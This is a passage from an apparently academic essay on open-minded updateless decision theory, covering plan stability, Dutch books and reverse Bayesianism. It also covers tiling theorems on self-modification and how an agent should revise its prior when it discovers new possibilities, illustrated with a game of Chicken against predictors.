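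Michael Bratman is more explicit. He thinks there is rational pressure to stick to a plan "so long as there is no problem with the plan", and a lethal oversight is surely a problem. He adds that a planner should take seriously how she will see matters when the plan is complete, and should usually avoid changes she will regret. This explains why his planner resists temptation. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up increases the current by too little to feel and earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down, and the high settings are excruciating. If he plans to stop at 50 but revises the plan whenever one more step looks attractive, he will end up in agony, so he should stop at 50. He knew from the beginning how attractive setting 51 would look, so he has learned nothing that counts against the plan, whereas an Alice who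 drinks the toxin despite her medicine has learned something that does.

Bratman has written about the stability of intentions, meaning their rational resistance to reconsideration. He notes that people with limited time often refrain from reconsidering out of habit, without deciding to. He judges those habits by their consequences, but he limits how far a good habit can justify each act that results from it. He does this to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is obeying a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would do more good. He contrasts his view with McClennen's unrestricted approach, but conjectures that the latter may suit the AI project of specifying an agent's high-level architecture. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman derives only a "modest plan conservatism" from the idea that a planning agent governs itself over time.

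Richard Holton's account of resolutions comes closest to describing what Alice does at time 0. According to Zhao's (2024) summary in a law-review comment, Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms to guard against contrary inclinations she anticipates, and weakness of will as abandoning resolutions too readily. Alice is weak-willed if she swerves because she sees the car coming, since she foresaw that temptation. But she did not resolve to withstand learning that some predictors dare regardless.

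Still, not every unanticipated thought releases her. The dissertation *Resolutions and Strength of Will* describes stability, a notion it finds in both Bratman and Holton, as a threshold. Considerations below the threshold do not prompt the agent to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have changed its mind, and the threshold is higher for resolutions than for ordinary intentions. An agent that follows EA-OMU has no such threshold, so it reconsiders after every discovery, however minor, and usually finds that the old plan was right.

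Holton gives a further reason for caution, which is that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires. A smoker who has resolved to quit starts to doubt, once he has a cigarette in his hand, that one more would do any harm. Similarly, Alice thinks of crazy predictors when she has most to gain from an excuse to swerve, so she may have discovered a real possibility or she may be inventing one. She can partly protect herself by asking what probability she would have given the idea if a friend had mentioned it the day before, but if she is frightened she may answer that question badly too. For human beings, this risk of self-deception is probably the best practical argument for closed-mindedness, at least under pressure.

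Bratman clearly allows an agent to abandon a plan after a discovery that would have changed it. Holton's definition and McClennen's double standpoint suggest the same, as does Gauthier's condition on one reading. But these exemptions do not fully support open-minded updatelessness, because they do not depend on the difference between a new possibility and new evidence. An ordinary planner who sees a car coming straight at her might well count that as a problem with her plan to drive on. A defender of EA-OMU therefore has to distinguish new possibilities from new evidence without help from the philosophy of planning.

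### A sure loss, or a loss to someone who knew more

Another defence of consistency is that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar to trade up each time. He starts with C and $100. After three trades he has C again and $97. The trader exploits only Alex's preferences and needs no information that Alex lacks. Some versions of the trick work even if Alex correctly foresees every offer.

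A bookie can similarly take money from an open-minded agent. Before Alice has heard of crazy predictors, he sells her a ticket that pays $10 if her predictor is normal. She is certain that it is, so she pays $10 for the ticket. The bookie then tells her about the crazy type. If she settles on p = 0.5, the ticket is now worth $5 to her, and she sells it back at that price. She has lost $5 whichever type of predictor she is about to meet. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book, and many philosophers think a rational agent would never accept one.

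But a Dutch book shows that the bettor is irrational only if the bookie knows no more than she does. Anyone can lose money to someone who knows something they don't, as Demski and colleagues point out in discussing agents who have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. Alice's bookie knew that the ticket might be worthless. He also knew that he was about to tell her so, and that her probability would fall, since it was already 1 and could not rise.

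Closed-mindedness would not have saved her money either. If she ignores the bookie's news and keeps the ticket, she breaks even when the predictor is normal and loses $10 when it is crazy. At p = 0.5 she loses $5 on average, the same amount she would otherwise have lost for certain. Her loss comes from paying full price for the ticket, which she did because she was certain of something she should have doubted.

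The same holds for policies. According to Jaffray, nobody disputes that a rational agent should avoid an option that is worse than another whatever happens. Alice's original list of possibilities contained only normal predictors, and on that list a policy of swerving after the discovery is such an option, because it gives her −1 while daring gives her 0. On the longer list it isn't, because swerving is much better than daring against a crazy predictor. Revising her policy is therefore a sure loss only according to the list she now knows is incomplete. An opponent who had the longer list all along may still profit from her revision, but that is a separate objection about other people's power over what she learns.

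### When the old plan gives no instruction

A closed-minded agent cannot always follow its plan. For example, a chess beginner might plan to answer any check by castling, a move that shifts the king and a rook together. His opponent then puts him in check and tells him that the rules forbid castling out of it. He cannot legally follow his plan, and he has no other plan for this situation.

The beginner could follow the closest permitted policy, as Macé and colleagues suggest, but he would first have to choose a measure of closeness. If he measures it by how the pieces move, the nearest legal substitute may be moving the king one step towards the rook, which could be a terrible move. If he measures it by purpose, he should look for another way to make his king safe, such as blocking the check with a bishop. But then he has to ask, as an open-minded player does, what he wanted from castling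 and how he would have pursued it had he known the rule.

If a closed-minded agent chooses again open-mindedly, but only when it cannot follow its plan, its behavior depends heavily on whether a rule forbids an act or merely punishes it. For example, a card player plans to raise by $50 with a certain hand. If he discovers that the house does not allow raises above $20, he reconsiders and perhaps folds. If he discovers instead that the house fines anyone $1,000 for a raise above $20, he can still follow his plan, so he raises by $50 and pays the fine. He would do the same if the fine were $1 million, even though the fine gives him much the same reason as the ban to wish he had planned differently.

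Both repairs give the agent something to do, but they weaken the reason to be closed-minded. An agent that trusts open-minded judgement when the old plan is impossible needs a reason to distrust it when the old plan is merely disastrous. The obvious reason is that other people respond to the agent's firmness. In that case firmness is worth having for its effects, which an open-minded agent can also value.

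### Whether an open-minded agent would bind itself

An agent can follow EA-OMU up to some point and then decide to stop. It might permanently lock in its current policy and ignore any later discoveries, at least for as long as the policy specifies an action. Macé and colleagues think an agent would want this only if at least one of three conditions holds.

Staying open-minded may take too much computation. After each discovery, the agent must set a new prior and compare policies again. Suppose this work is equivalent to a loss of 0.1 for Alice each time, and that one discovery in fifty changes her policy and saves her 4. The average saving is 0.08 per discovery, which is less than 0.1, so she would do better to stop looking. However, she must estimate these savings without yet knowing what she would discover.

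The agent may also fear that staying open-minded will lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would lure him into danger, so he told his companions to tie him to the mast and to resist when he tried to free himself. He had good reason to distrust the judgement he would have while listening. But his method was crude, because his companions would also have ignored him if he had noticed that the ship was heading for a rock. An agent that closes its mind to keep out corrupt ideas also keeps out sound ones, so the fear justifies binding only if corruption is likely or harmful enough to outweigh the corrections the agent will miss.

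Finally, the environment may treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently even when everything else about them is the same. Macé and colleagues give the example of other agents who find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. Suppose a friend tells Alice about crazy predictors the day before the game, and she settles on p = 0.05. Always daring is then her best policy, worth −0.5, provided that normal predictors read her correctly. But suppose that one normal predictor in ten misjudges an open-minded driver, expects her to find some reason to swerve, and dares. Always daring is now worth

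0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 0.1 × (−10) = −1.45

which is worse than the −1 she would get by swerving when dared. If she can make herself closed-minded in a way that every normal predictor can verify, she gets −0.5 again. An open-minded Alice would bind herself here, because by her own revised prior the binding gains her 0.5 over the best she can do without it.

Critics sometimes present such cases as a defeat for open-mindedness. A theory that recommends adopting a different theory does look unstable, and Demski and colleagues regard this as a kind of inconsistency, one that causal decision theory shows in Newcomb's problem. A defender of open-minded updatelessness has replied that it matters whether the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could harm it, such as other agents who would punish it for doing so. If it knows of such reasons and gives them enough weight, the open-minded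 criterion itself recommends that it stop being open-minded. If it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to believe that staying open-minded will do more harm than good, so the agent may as well continue.

On this reply, EA-OMU is a standard for judging policies, including policies about how to make later decisions, and an agent can satisfy it by arranging not to apply it again. This seems coherent, and it gives a different reason for binding than the closed-minded rule, under which an agent ignores discoveries whether or not she gains anything by it. But the only difference is how the agent came to be bound. Once Alice has closed her mind, she will keep her policy after her next discovery, just as she would if she had been closed-minded from the start, and if the omission is serious she will suffer for it in the same way.

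### A theorem about agents that leave themselves alone

Demski and colleagues study when an agent would not want to change itself. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to get rid of it, so the property repeats over time like tiles on a floor. They give a short proof that an agent using UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself.

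The proof treats self-modification as one of the acts that a policy can prescribe. Suppose Alice can weld her steering wheel on Monday, so that she must drive straight on Tuesday. Consider the policy "weld on Monday; on Tuesday, swerve if dared". The second half is idle, since she will be unable to swerve. Demski and colleagues assume that every self-modifying act has a harmless double, which looks the same from outside and changes nothing. Alice could hold the torch to the wheel and only pretend to weld. To find what they call the *effective policy*, replace the self-modifying act with its double and write the behaviour it would have forced directly into the policy. Here this gives "pretend to weld on Monday; on Tuesday, drive on if dared". If the result still contains self-modifying acts, repeat the procedure until none remain. (They assume that it always comes to an end and gives a single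 answer.)

They also need to assume that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, which they call Policy Fairness. Let m be any policy that includes self-modification, and let eff(m) be its effective policy.

1. Since eff(m) contains no self-modifying acts, there is nothing left to replace, and its effective policy is itself: eff(eff(m)) = eff(m).
2. So m and eff(m) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness EU(m) = EU(eff(m)).
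3. For every self-modifying policy there is therefore a policy without self-modification that is exactly as good, and no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than all the others.

UDT 1.1 chooses a policy with the highest expected utility, so it never has to modify itself to get the best result. It may be indifferent to modifying itself, so the theorem rules out only a strict preference for doing so. The proof makes precise the earlier idea that an updateless agent doesn't need contracts or other commitment devices.

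Policy Fairness is the most important assumption. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is. A fair problem can punish agents for walking east, because they can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Without an assumption like this, no stability theorem is possible, because the environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves.

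Two of the reasons Macé and colleagues give for binding violate this assumption. If deliberation uses resources, two agents can behave identically while one uses more of them. If predictors can verify an agent that won't reconsider more easily than one that might, they reward the agent for something besides its behaviour. The theorem also doesn't cover the fear of later beliefs or preferences, because its proof uses one probability distribution and one utility function throughout, so the agent never faces a later self that judges by different ones.

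The theorem does not cover awareness growth, because it assumes a fixed prior and a fixed set of observations. At time 0, Alice's set lacks the situation in which she sees a dare and knows about both types. Closing her mind and keeping it open lead to different acts only in that situation, so the two options have the same effective policy for the observations in her set, and she is indifferent between them. The theorem holds only because she cannot see the difference, so it is not evidence that she trusts the Alice who will make the discovery.

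Suppose someone adds the missing observation to Alice's list without changing her prior. She is told that she will learn something that makes her swerve, but not what it is, and she remains certain that every predictor is normal. She now expects −1 if she leaves the wheel alone and 0 if she welds it, so she welds it. If she used the revised prior with p = 0.5, she would leave the wheel alone. In either case she judges everything by a single prior. An open-minded agent uses one prior before the discovery and another after it, and the proof does not guarantee that the earlier agent will be willing to let the later one decide.

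Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem for a related reason. Because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, there isn't really one decision-maker trusting another. They want a result that satisfies what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call the Vingean Principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, even when the agent cannot predict the successor's choices.

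They get closer with UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time. Their best theorem allows the agent not to know what it will do later, as long as it knows that it will follow the rule of UDT 1.0. They assume, among other things, that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent can estimate how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An open-minded agent would need this general kind of trust, since it can't foresee what its more aware self will choose. But this theorem also keeps the prior fixed.

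Another objection to these results does not involve unawareness. In the discussion of an online essay by Demski, a commenter argued that an updateless agent who reasons evidentially may want to restrain its later self, even though both use the same prior, because the prior may correlate their decisions with different things. Suppose that if Alice gives away $5 tomorrow, this would be strong evidence that ten similar agents will each send her $1. Tomorrow's Alice gives, expecting a net gain of $5. But suppose that today's decision about whether to restrain her is not correlated with what those ten agents do. Today's Alice then expects restraint to save $5 without affecting what she receives, so she prefers to restrain tomorrow's Alice. The commenter's example was a human who programs an early AI system and a superintelligence that descends from it a thousand years later. The human's decision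 is probably correlated mostly with those of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences.

Demski replied that stability results always depend on assumptions, and that the useful question is which assumptions exclude the counterexample. Here, the required assumption is that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that would force it. He saw this as similar in spirit to fairness, because deciding now and binding oneself earlier are two ways of arriving at the same policy, and the theorems already assume that how an agent arrives at its policy does not affect how the world responds. The commenter agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but thought it was a big assumption that should not be relied on in practice. Demski allowed that UDT may need generalizing. He would also count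 it as a success if, without the assumption, UDT failed to preserve itself but chose a sensible successor.

The assumption is harder to accept when awareness grows. After many discoveries, an agent reasons about things its earlier self had never conceived of, so its decisions are likely to resemble those of other well-informed agents more than those of the self that made the plan. If the earlier self can foresee this, it has a reason to bind its later self even if it expects every future revision of its prior to be an improvement.

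## Setting the prior one should have had

The open-minded rule does not specify how the agent should revise her prior, and whether a revision improves the prior depends on the method she uses. Economists and philosophers have proposed several methods. In the game of Chicken, some lead her to drive on and others to swerve.

### Keeping the old proportions

Suppose Alice had always known of two types of predictor, the normal type and a timid type that swerves whatever she does. She gave the normal type a probability of 0.75 and the timid type 0.25. She then thinks of the crazy type and gives it 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the other two. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, hold that the ratio between those two should stay at 3:1, so Alice's new probabilities are 0.6 for normal, 0.2 for timid and 0.2 for crazy. In general, if the new possibility gets probability p, the agent multiplies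 each old probability by 1 − p.

The name comes from running ordinary updating backwards. If Alice had started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and then learned that no predictor is crazy, conditioning would have given her 0.75 and 0.25.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule by assuming that a discovery does not change an agent's preference between two options that have the same result in every newly discovered case. Before the discovery, Alice is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the predictor is normal and a ticket that pays $3 if it is timid, since each is worth $0.75 to her. Neither ticket pays anything if the predictor is crazy, so she is still indifferent after the discovery. She therefore still thinks the normal type is three times as likely as the timid one.

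The ratio can affect how she should drive. Let n, t and c be the probabilities of the normal, timid and crazy types. Always daring is still worth −10c, because a timid predictor swerves anyway. Swerving when dared still loses 1 to the normal and crazy types but nothing to the timid type, so it is worth −(n + c). With the probabilities above, always daring is worth −2 and swerving when dared is worth −0.8, so she should swerve when dared. If the ratio of normal to timid stays at 3:1, this holds whenever c is above 1/13.

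The 0.2 does not follow from the rule. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new possibility, but they deny that this is a special weakness, since standard Bayesian theory doesn't specify a starting prior either. Economists usually infer a person's prior from her preferences among acts, and they could infer her probability for the new possibility in the same way.

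This is a fair defence of a theory about how a person's choices fit together, but it doesn't help Alice, who needs p to work out which act to prefer. She could ask herself what odds she would accept on a bet that the predictor is crazy, but she would be asking after the predictor had dared, which would probably influence her answer.

Alice is worse off still in the original game, where she knew only of the normal type and so has no ratio between old hypotheses to preserve. Any value of p satisfies reverse Bayesianism, so the rule doesn't settle whether she should drive on or swerve. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) also points out that the rule does not fully determine the revised probabilities, and proposes a further assumption to narrow them down. Alice would still need a reason to think that such an assumption was true of predictors.

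### Discoveries that change the proportions

Even where there is a ratio to preserve, preserving it can be a mistake. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying at your friend Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You know that Bob is a tenant, and you can think of only two people who might be there, Bob and his landlord. You give each a probability of 1/2. You also give 1/2 to "the singer is a tenant", because Bob is the only tenant you have in mind. Then it occurs to you that Bob may have a flatmate.

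If you keep the old ratios, the landlord must remain exactly as likely as Bob and exactly as likely as "a tenant", so "Bob" and "a tenant" must be equally likely. But a singing tenant could now be either Bob or the flatmate, so this holds only if the flatmate has probability zero, which is absurd if a flatmate is at all plausible. If you instead give each of the three people probability 1/3, the ratio of landlord to tenant changes from 1:1 to 1:2, as it should.

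A defender of the rule can restrict it to the most specific possibilities on the old list, here the landlord and Bob. This is closer to what Karni and Vierø proposed, and it allows the answer 1/3 each. Pettigrew has a counterexample to this version too. He considers whether his friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and gives each 1/3. He then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals, and wants to give 1/4 to each of the four positions. "Liberal" now has probability 1/2, twice that of "conservative". Pettigrew defends this by saying that he would have divided his probability this way if he had known of all four positions from the start.

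Pettigrew's example is less convincing than Mahtani's. Someone could object that learning a finer classification of liberals is no reason to think there are more of them. Pettigrew answers that the levels of a political classification are partly a matter of politics, and so are a poor guide to how common each position is. That may be right, but it is as much a reason to doubt counting four positions as counting three.

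A more general objection is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may have been planning a surprise party for his birthday. He had not considered this, and he now thinks it much more likely that they are only friends.

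Suppose that before he saw anything, he thought friendship nine times as likely as an affair. He also thought that an affair would lead to a secret visit with probability 0.4, and friendship with probability 0.002. After he sees the visit, an affair is about 22 times as likely as friendship (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 against 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018). Once he thinks of the party, he raises the probability that friends would make such a visit to 0.1, and friendship becomes more than twice as likely as an affair (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 against 0.04).

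His ratio after seeing the visit has changed greatly, but his ratio from before the visit is still nine to one, because the party only changed his view of how friends might behave. Open-minded updatelessness concerns the prior at time 0, so some of the counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism may not apply to a prior set from that standpoint.

Mahtani's example still applies. If you had thought of the flatmate before you heard any singing, you would already have thought it more likely that the next person in the shower would be a tenant. The same can happen in Chicken. Macé and colleagues mention that an evolutionary process might have given predictors a preference for crashing. Suppose Alice comes up with the crazy type by imagining such a process, and realizes that it would also have eliminated most timid predictors. She gives the crazy type a probability of 0.08 and now thinks normal predictors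 are nine times as common as timid ones, instead of three times. Always daring is worth −0.8 and swerving when dared about −0.91, so she should drive on. If she had kept the ratio at 3:1, swerving would have been worth −0.77, and she would have swerved because of an opinion about timid predictors that she no longer holds.

### Applying the arguments for conditioning to a discovery

Philosophers have argued that an agent who responds to evidence in any way other than conditioning will make worse choices or hold less accurate beliefs. Pettigrew examines six of these arguments, three about practical benefits and three about accuracy, and asks what each implies when an agent discovers a possibility instead of receiving evidence. Their implications for discoveries differ, and none of them gives Alice a value for p.

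Two of the arguments compare plans for updating. The agent considers each piece of evidence it might receive and uses its prior to calculate which plan has the highest expected value. Alice cannot list the discoveries she might make, because she would make each one by thinking of it. Pettigrew suggests that her plan could be a disposition she has never consciously considered. But her prior still gives no probabilities to the ways her awareness might grow, so she cannot calculate the expected value of any plan, and the arguments place no limits on how she revises.

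Somebody else could supply the missing probabilities and leave her old ones unchanged. The arguments would then require her to keep all her old probabilities. Pettigrew objects that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since it takes the old probabilities as the right standpoint for judging the new ones.

Two further arguments show that an agent can avoid a sure loss, of money in one argument and of accuracy in the other, only if its present probabilities are a weighted average of those it might hold later. This is a very weak requirement. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that Jan is on the left may jump to 90% after one discovery if she would have dropped to 10% after another. Alice can satisfy the requirement even though her probability for the normal type falls from 1 to 1 − p, because the average can give all its weight to the case in which she discovers nothing and stays certain.

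The last two arguments use the old prior to choose the new probabilities directly. The agent ignores any cases that the evidence has ruled out and adopts the probabilities with the highest expected accuracy under the prior, or those expected to lead to the best choices. If a discovery only divides an old possibility into parts and brings no evidence, the agent keeps the old probabilities. The probability of "liberal" would have to stay at 1/3 however many kinds of liberal there turned out to be, which Pettigrew considers too strict. If the discovery adds something outside the old list, the agent cannot calculate expected values at all, because the prior assigns no probability to some of the cases that must be averaged.

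Alice's discovery seems to be of this second sort. Under the "refinement view" of awareness growth that de Canson defends, one could instead say that Alice has divided her old idea of "the predictor" into two kinds. The probabilities of the two kinds must then sum to 1, but she can divide the total between them as she likes. On either description, p could have any value.

A different betting argument does rule out p = 0. In Pettigrew's example, a person gives probability 1/3 to each of Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative, and so is willing to pay £1 for each of three tickets, one per view, that pay £3 if Jan holds that view. If Jan holds one of those views, the person breaks even. If Jan is a leftist, which the person had not considered, all three tickets are worthless and the person loses £3. The person cannot gain in any case. Alice is in the same position if she knows about crazy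 predictors but remains certain that hers is normal, so she has a reason to make p greater than zero.

Pettigrew concludes that these arguments bind an agent only while it still trusts its old prior. It may stop trusting that prior when it realizes that it would have started with different probabilities if it had been aware of the new possibility. It is then free to choose a new prior over the longer list of possibilities and update it on all its evidence. Usually the agent loses trust in only part of the old prior. For example, someone who discovers that Jan might be a leftist has no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild. In a related model by Schipper (2025), an agent has degrees of confidence in several priors and acts on the one it trusts most. A discovery can change which prior that is, so even a slight lack of confidence in the original prior can make the agent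 appear to violate reverse Bayesianism.

Pettigrew's agent asks the same question as an open-minded one, but Pettigrew is describing when people tend to abandon their priors. He denies that there is a norm about when they should, whereas the open-minded rule requires a revision every time awareness grows. His agent also updates the new prior on the evidence, which an open-minded updateless agent does not do.

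### Indifference, simplicity and ur-priors

Some philosophers think that a given body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities. On this view, Alice can work out the right prior for the longer list directly, without knowing how it relates to her old prior, but she needs a principle for doing so.

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. It produced the even split that made Alice swerve at p = 1/2. But she can divide the possibilities more finely. Some crazy predictors dare by mistake, some because they misjudged her, and some because they like crashing. If she counts these as three types alongside the normal one, p rises to 3/4. If she instead divides the normal predictors by ten colours of car and keeps the crazy ones as a single type, p is 1/11, which is below the threshold of 1/10, and she drives on.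 The colour of the car is irrelevant, but she can't learn that from the principle, so she has to decide which divisions matter before she uses it.

She could instead give more probability to simpler hypotheses. In one common version, each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. If describing the crazy type takes three more digits than describing the normal type, the odds are 1 to 8 and p is 1/9, so Alice swerves. If it takes four more, the odds are 1 to 16 and p is 1/17, so she drives on. The crazy type may even be the simpler one, since "dares whatever happens" is a shorter description than "predicts the other driver and chooses the best reply". It becomes longer only if Alice adds an explanation of why a driver who can predict her would ignore the prediction. Macé and colleagues think that general principles such as indifference and simplicity might be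 a useful starting point, though the computations will often be intractable.

They are more attracted to a set of principles that an agent can apply to whatever possibilities it is aware of. As a slightly more realistic example, they suggest that Alice might consider the evolutionary processes that could have produced her opponent and how common each type would be under each process. Suppose she gives 0.9 to a process that makes 1% of predictors crazy and 0.1 to one that makes 40% of them crazy. Then

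p = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049

and she drives on. If she had given the processes 0.7 and 0.3, p would have been 0.127 and she would have swerved. She still needs probabilities for the processes, but she may have had opinions about those before the game. In that case p follows from things she already believed, and she has much less room to choose the answer that suits her.

One can also treat an agent's general standards for responding to evidence as a kind of prior. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys rules under which an agent's probabilities at any time should equal its "ur-prior" conditional on the evidence it has then. The agent returns to the ur-prior at every step instead of updating its previous probabilities, so it doesn't carry forward mistakes in them.

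Meacham's earlier paper *Binding and Its Consequences* uses a similar idea in decision theory. It proposes cohesive decision theory, in which an agent estimates the probabilities it started with and does its part in the plan that had the highest expected utility under them. The theory is very close to updatelessness but does not cover awareness growth. One of the originators of open-minded updatelessness has suggested extending the theory by treating the ur-prior as the prior the agent would or should have had if it had been more aware.

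Whether this works depends on what an ur-prior is. If it is the probabilities the agent began with, Alice's contains nothing about crazy predictors, and following it makes her closed-minded. If it represents her standards for judging evidence, she can apply those standards to a type of predictor she has only just thought of. Meacham favours a version of the second reading in which the standards must also satisfy any further requirements of rationality.

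He distinguishes two ways for such a theory to handle new ideas. It can treat the agent's earlier ignorance as an error, which the agent corrects by returning to the right ur-prior. Or it can let the discovery change the ur-prior, in which case the agent was not at fault before. Alice reaches the same p either way. But the first option fits the argument that she should defer to her more aware self because her original certainty was a mistake. If she was blameless and her ur-prior has changed, she needs some other reason to judge a plan made at time 0 by a standard she acquired later.

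### Keeping the dare out of the prior

Alice must set p without counting the dare as evidence, even though the dare made her think of the crazy type. If she counts it, p goes to 1, because only a crazy predictor would have dared a driver with her policy, and she swerves as an updateful agent would.

Asking what she would have thought if she had not seen the dare does not help if the question is taken literally, because she would never have thought of crazy predictors. Philosophers meet a similar difficulty when they ask how strongly a known fact supports a theory, and some have suggested using the probabilities a person would have if she did not know the fact. Meacham replies that there are many ways to fill in such a story, and some give the wrong answer. He borrows an example from Patrick Maher about an author who knows her books are popular and takes this as a sign that they are important.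 If she did not know they were popular, she would not regard popularity as a sign of importance, so the probabilities she would have had in that case cannot show that she now counts popularity as evidence of importance.

Alice would need to imagine getting the idea of crazy predictors in a way that carried no information about how common they are. She might imagine that a friend mentioned them the day before, but what she should infer from that depends on how the friend learned of them. If the friend had just been hit by one, the mention would be evidence that they are common, but if the friend had read about them in a novel, it would be hardly any evidence. She cannot use her past probabilities either, because she had none for crazy predictors.

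It seems better to ignore her imagined past and work from what she knew at time 0. Her calculation with the evolutionary processes does this. It uses her opinions about where predictors come from and leaves out the dare. She can do this calculation now, though she could not have done it before she had the idea.

This keeps the dare out of her probabilities, but the dare still affects which possibilities are on her list. Suppose the best judgement available at time 0 is that 8% of predictors are crazy and 30% are timid, and Alice starts out unaware of both types. The dare makes her think of the crazy type but not the timid type, which never dares. With only the normal and crazy types on her list, always daring is worth −0.8 and swerving when dared is worth −1, so she drives on. If the timid type had also been on her list, swerving when dared would have been worth −0.7, because a timid predictor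 swerves whatever she plans and she loses nothing to it, so she should have swerved.

In this case Alice never counts the dare as evidence, but it still leads her to the wrong policy. She can partly guard against this by asking, after each discovery, what she might have thought of if she had seen the opposite. That would probably bring the timid type to mind, but it won't turn up everything that a different observation could have suggested.

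Philosophers disagree about whether a discovery can be separated into stages. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani's counterexamples by distinguishing the change in the agent's awareness from the later step of extending its probabilities to the new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson reject a different separation, in which the agent first adds the new possibility while keeping the ratios between its old probabilities, and then changes those ratios in a second step of ordinary learning. They object that nothing happens to the agent that would explain the second step. For example, when physicists first heard of Einstein's special theory of relativity, they changed their views about the speed of light because of the theory itself, and did not need a separate observation to learn that it was relevant.

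Their objection has less force against Alice, who really has made an observation and is trying to set it aside. But they also argue that new ideas change how an agent understands its old ones, so there may be no sharp boundary between the beliefs that a discovery affects and those it doesn't. Alice used to think that if she drove on, the predictor was certain to swerve. She now thinks this is true only of normal predictors. When she asks what she knew at time 0, she has to decide whether to include that old belief, and if so in what form.

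### When the choice of p matters

Reverse Bayesianism does not restrict p in Alice's case, the betting argument rules out only p = 0, and the other methods depend on choices she has to make herself. Two agents with the same evidence and discoveries could therefore both follow EA-OMU yet respond differently to a dare.

Often this won't matter. Suppose every method that Alice finds reasonable gives a p between 0.05 and 0.5. If a crash costs her 100, she should swerve for any p in that range. If a crash costs her only 1.5, the threshold is 2/3 and she should drive on. The rule fails to settle her choice only when the threshold is inside that range, as it is when a crash costs 10. She can check this without deciding on an exact p.

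If the threshold does lie inside the range, it matters whether she can change her mind. Suppose she settles on 0.05 and later, with no new evidence and no new ideas, comes to prefer 0.15. Measured by squared error, she would have been more accurate if she had held 0.1 throughout. Her total error would have been 1.62 instead of 1.625 if the predictor is crazy, and 0.02 instead of 0.025 if it is normal. Pettigrew does not think this makes the change irrational, because by the time she reconsiders, she can no longer choose what she believed earlier, and keeping 0.05 is not guaranteed to be more accurate than moving to 0.15.

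That may be a good defence of her beliefs, but the change also takes her across the threshold. A normal predictor that foresees the change will dare her, even though she was willing to drive on when p was 0.05. Her threat is therefore only as reliable as her method for setting p.

A closed-minded agent avoids this problem, but only by acting as if p were zero, the one value that the betting argument excludes. Alice can instead commit at time 0 to a method for setting priors, before she knows which answer she would like it to give. For example, she might decide always to work from processes she already believes in, and to look for the opposite of whatever has just occurred to her. She doesn't need to know what she will discover to choose a method, but she has no guarantee that the method will suit the discovery.

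## Committing while expecting to discover more

An agent that chooses in advance a method for setting priors must already suspect that it will need one. In the original game, Alice doesn't suspect this, because at time 0 she is certain that every predictor is normal. A more cautious Alice would admit that her list of predictors may be incomplete. She still can't plan for crazy predictors before she has thought of them, but the admission can affect what she commits to and how firmly.

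### A hypothesis without content

Bayesian reasoning normally assumes that the true hypothesis is on the agent's initial list. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2015) drops this assumption. It calls its approach open-minded Bayesianism, and Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from it. The list ends with a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the others is. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it part of the catch-all's probability and keeps the rest for whatever is still missing. The probabilities of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another, as in reverse Bayesianism.

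Suppose Alice gives normal predictors a probability of 0.8 and the catch-all 0.2. When she thinks of the crazy type, she can move 0.15 to it and keep 0.05 in reserve. Her probability for normal predictors stays at 0.8, whereas in the original game it had to fall from 1. Her earlier probabilities were less mistaken this time, because they left room for a type she hadn't thought of. But if she decides that the crazy type should have had 0.3, the catch-all's 0.2 is too small to cover it, and she has to admit that she was overconfident about normal predictors.

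A catch-all is hard to combine with evidence because nobody can say what it predicts. For example, a doctor might give probability 0.8 to the illnesses she knows and 0.2 to an illness that nobody has described. Of patients with the known illnesses, 1% get a certain rash. When she sees the rash, the probability of the catch-all should drop to 0 if an undescribed illness would never cause it, and rise to about 0.96 if it always would. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore represent the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one.

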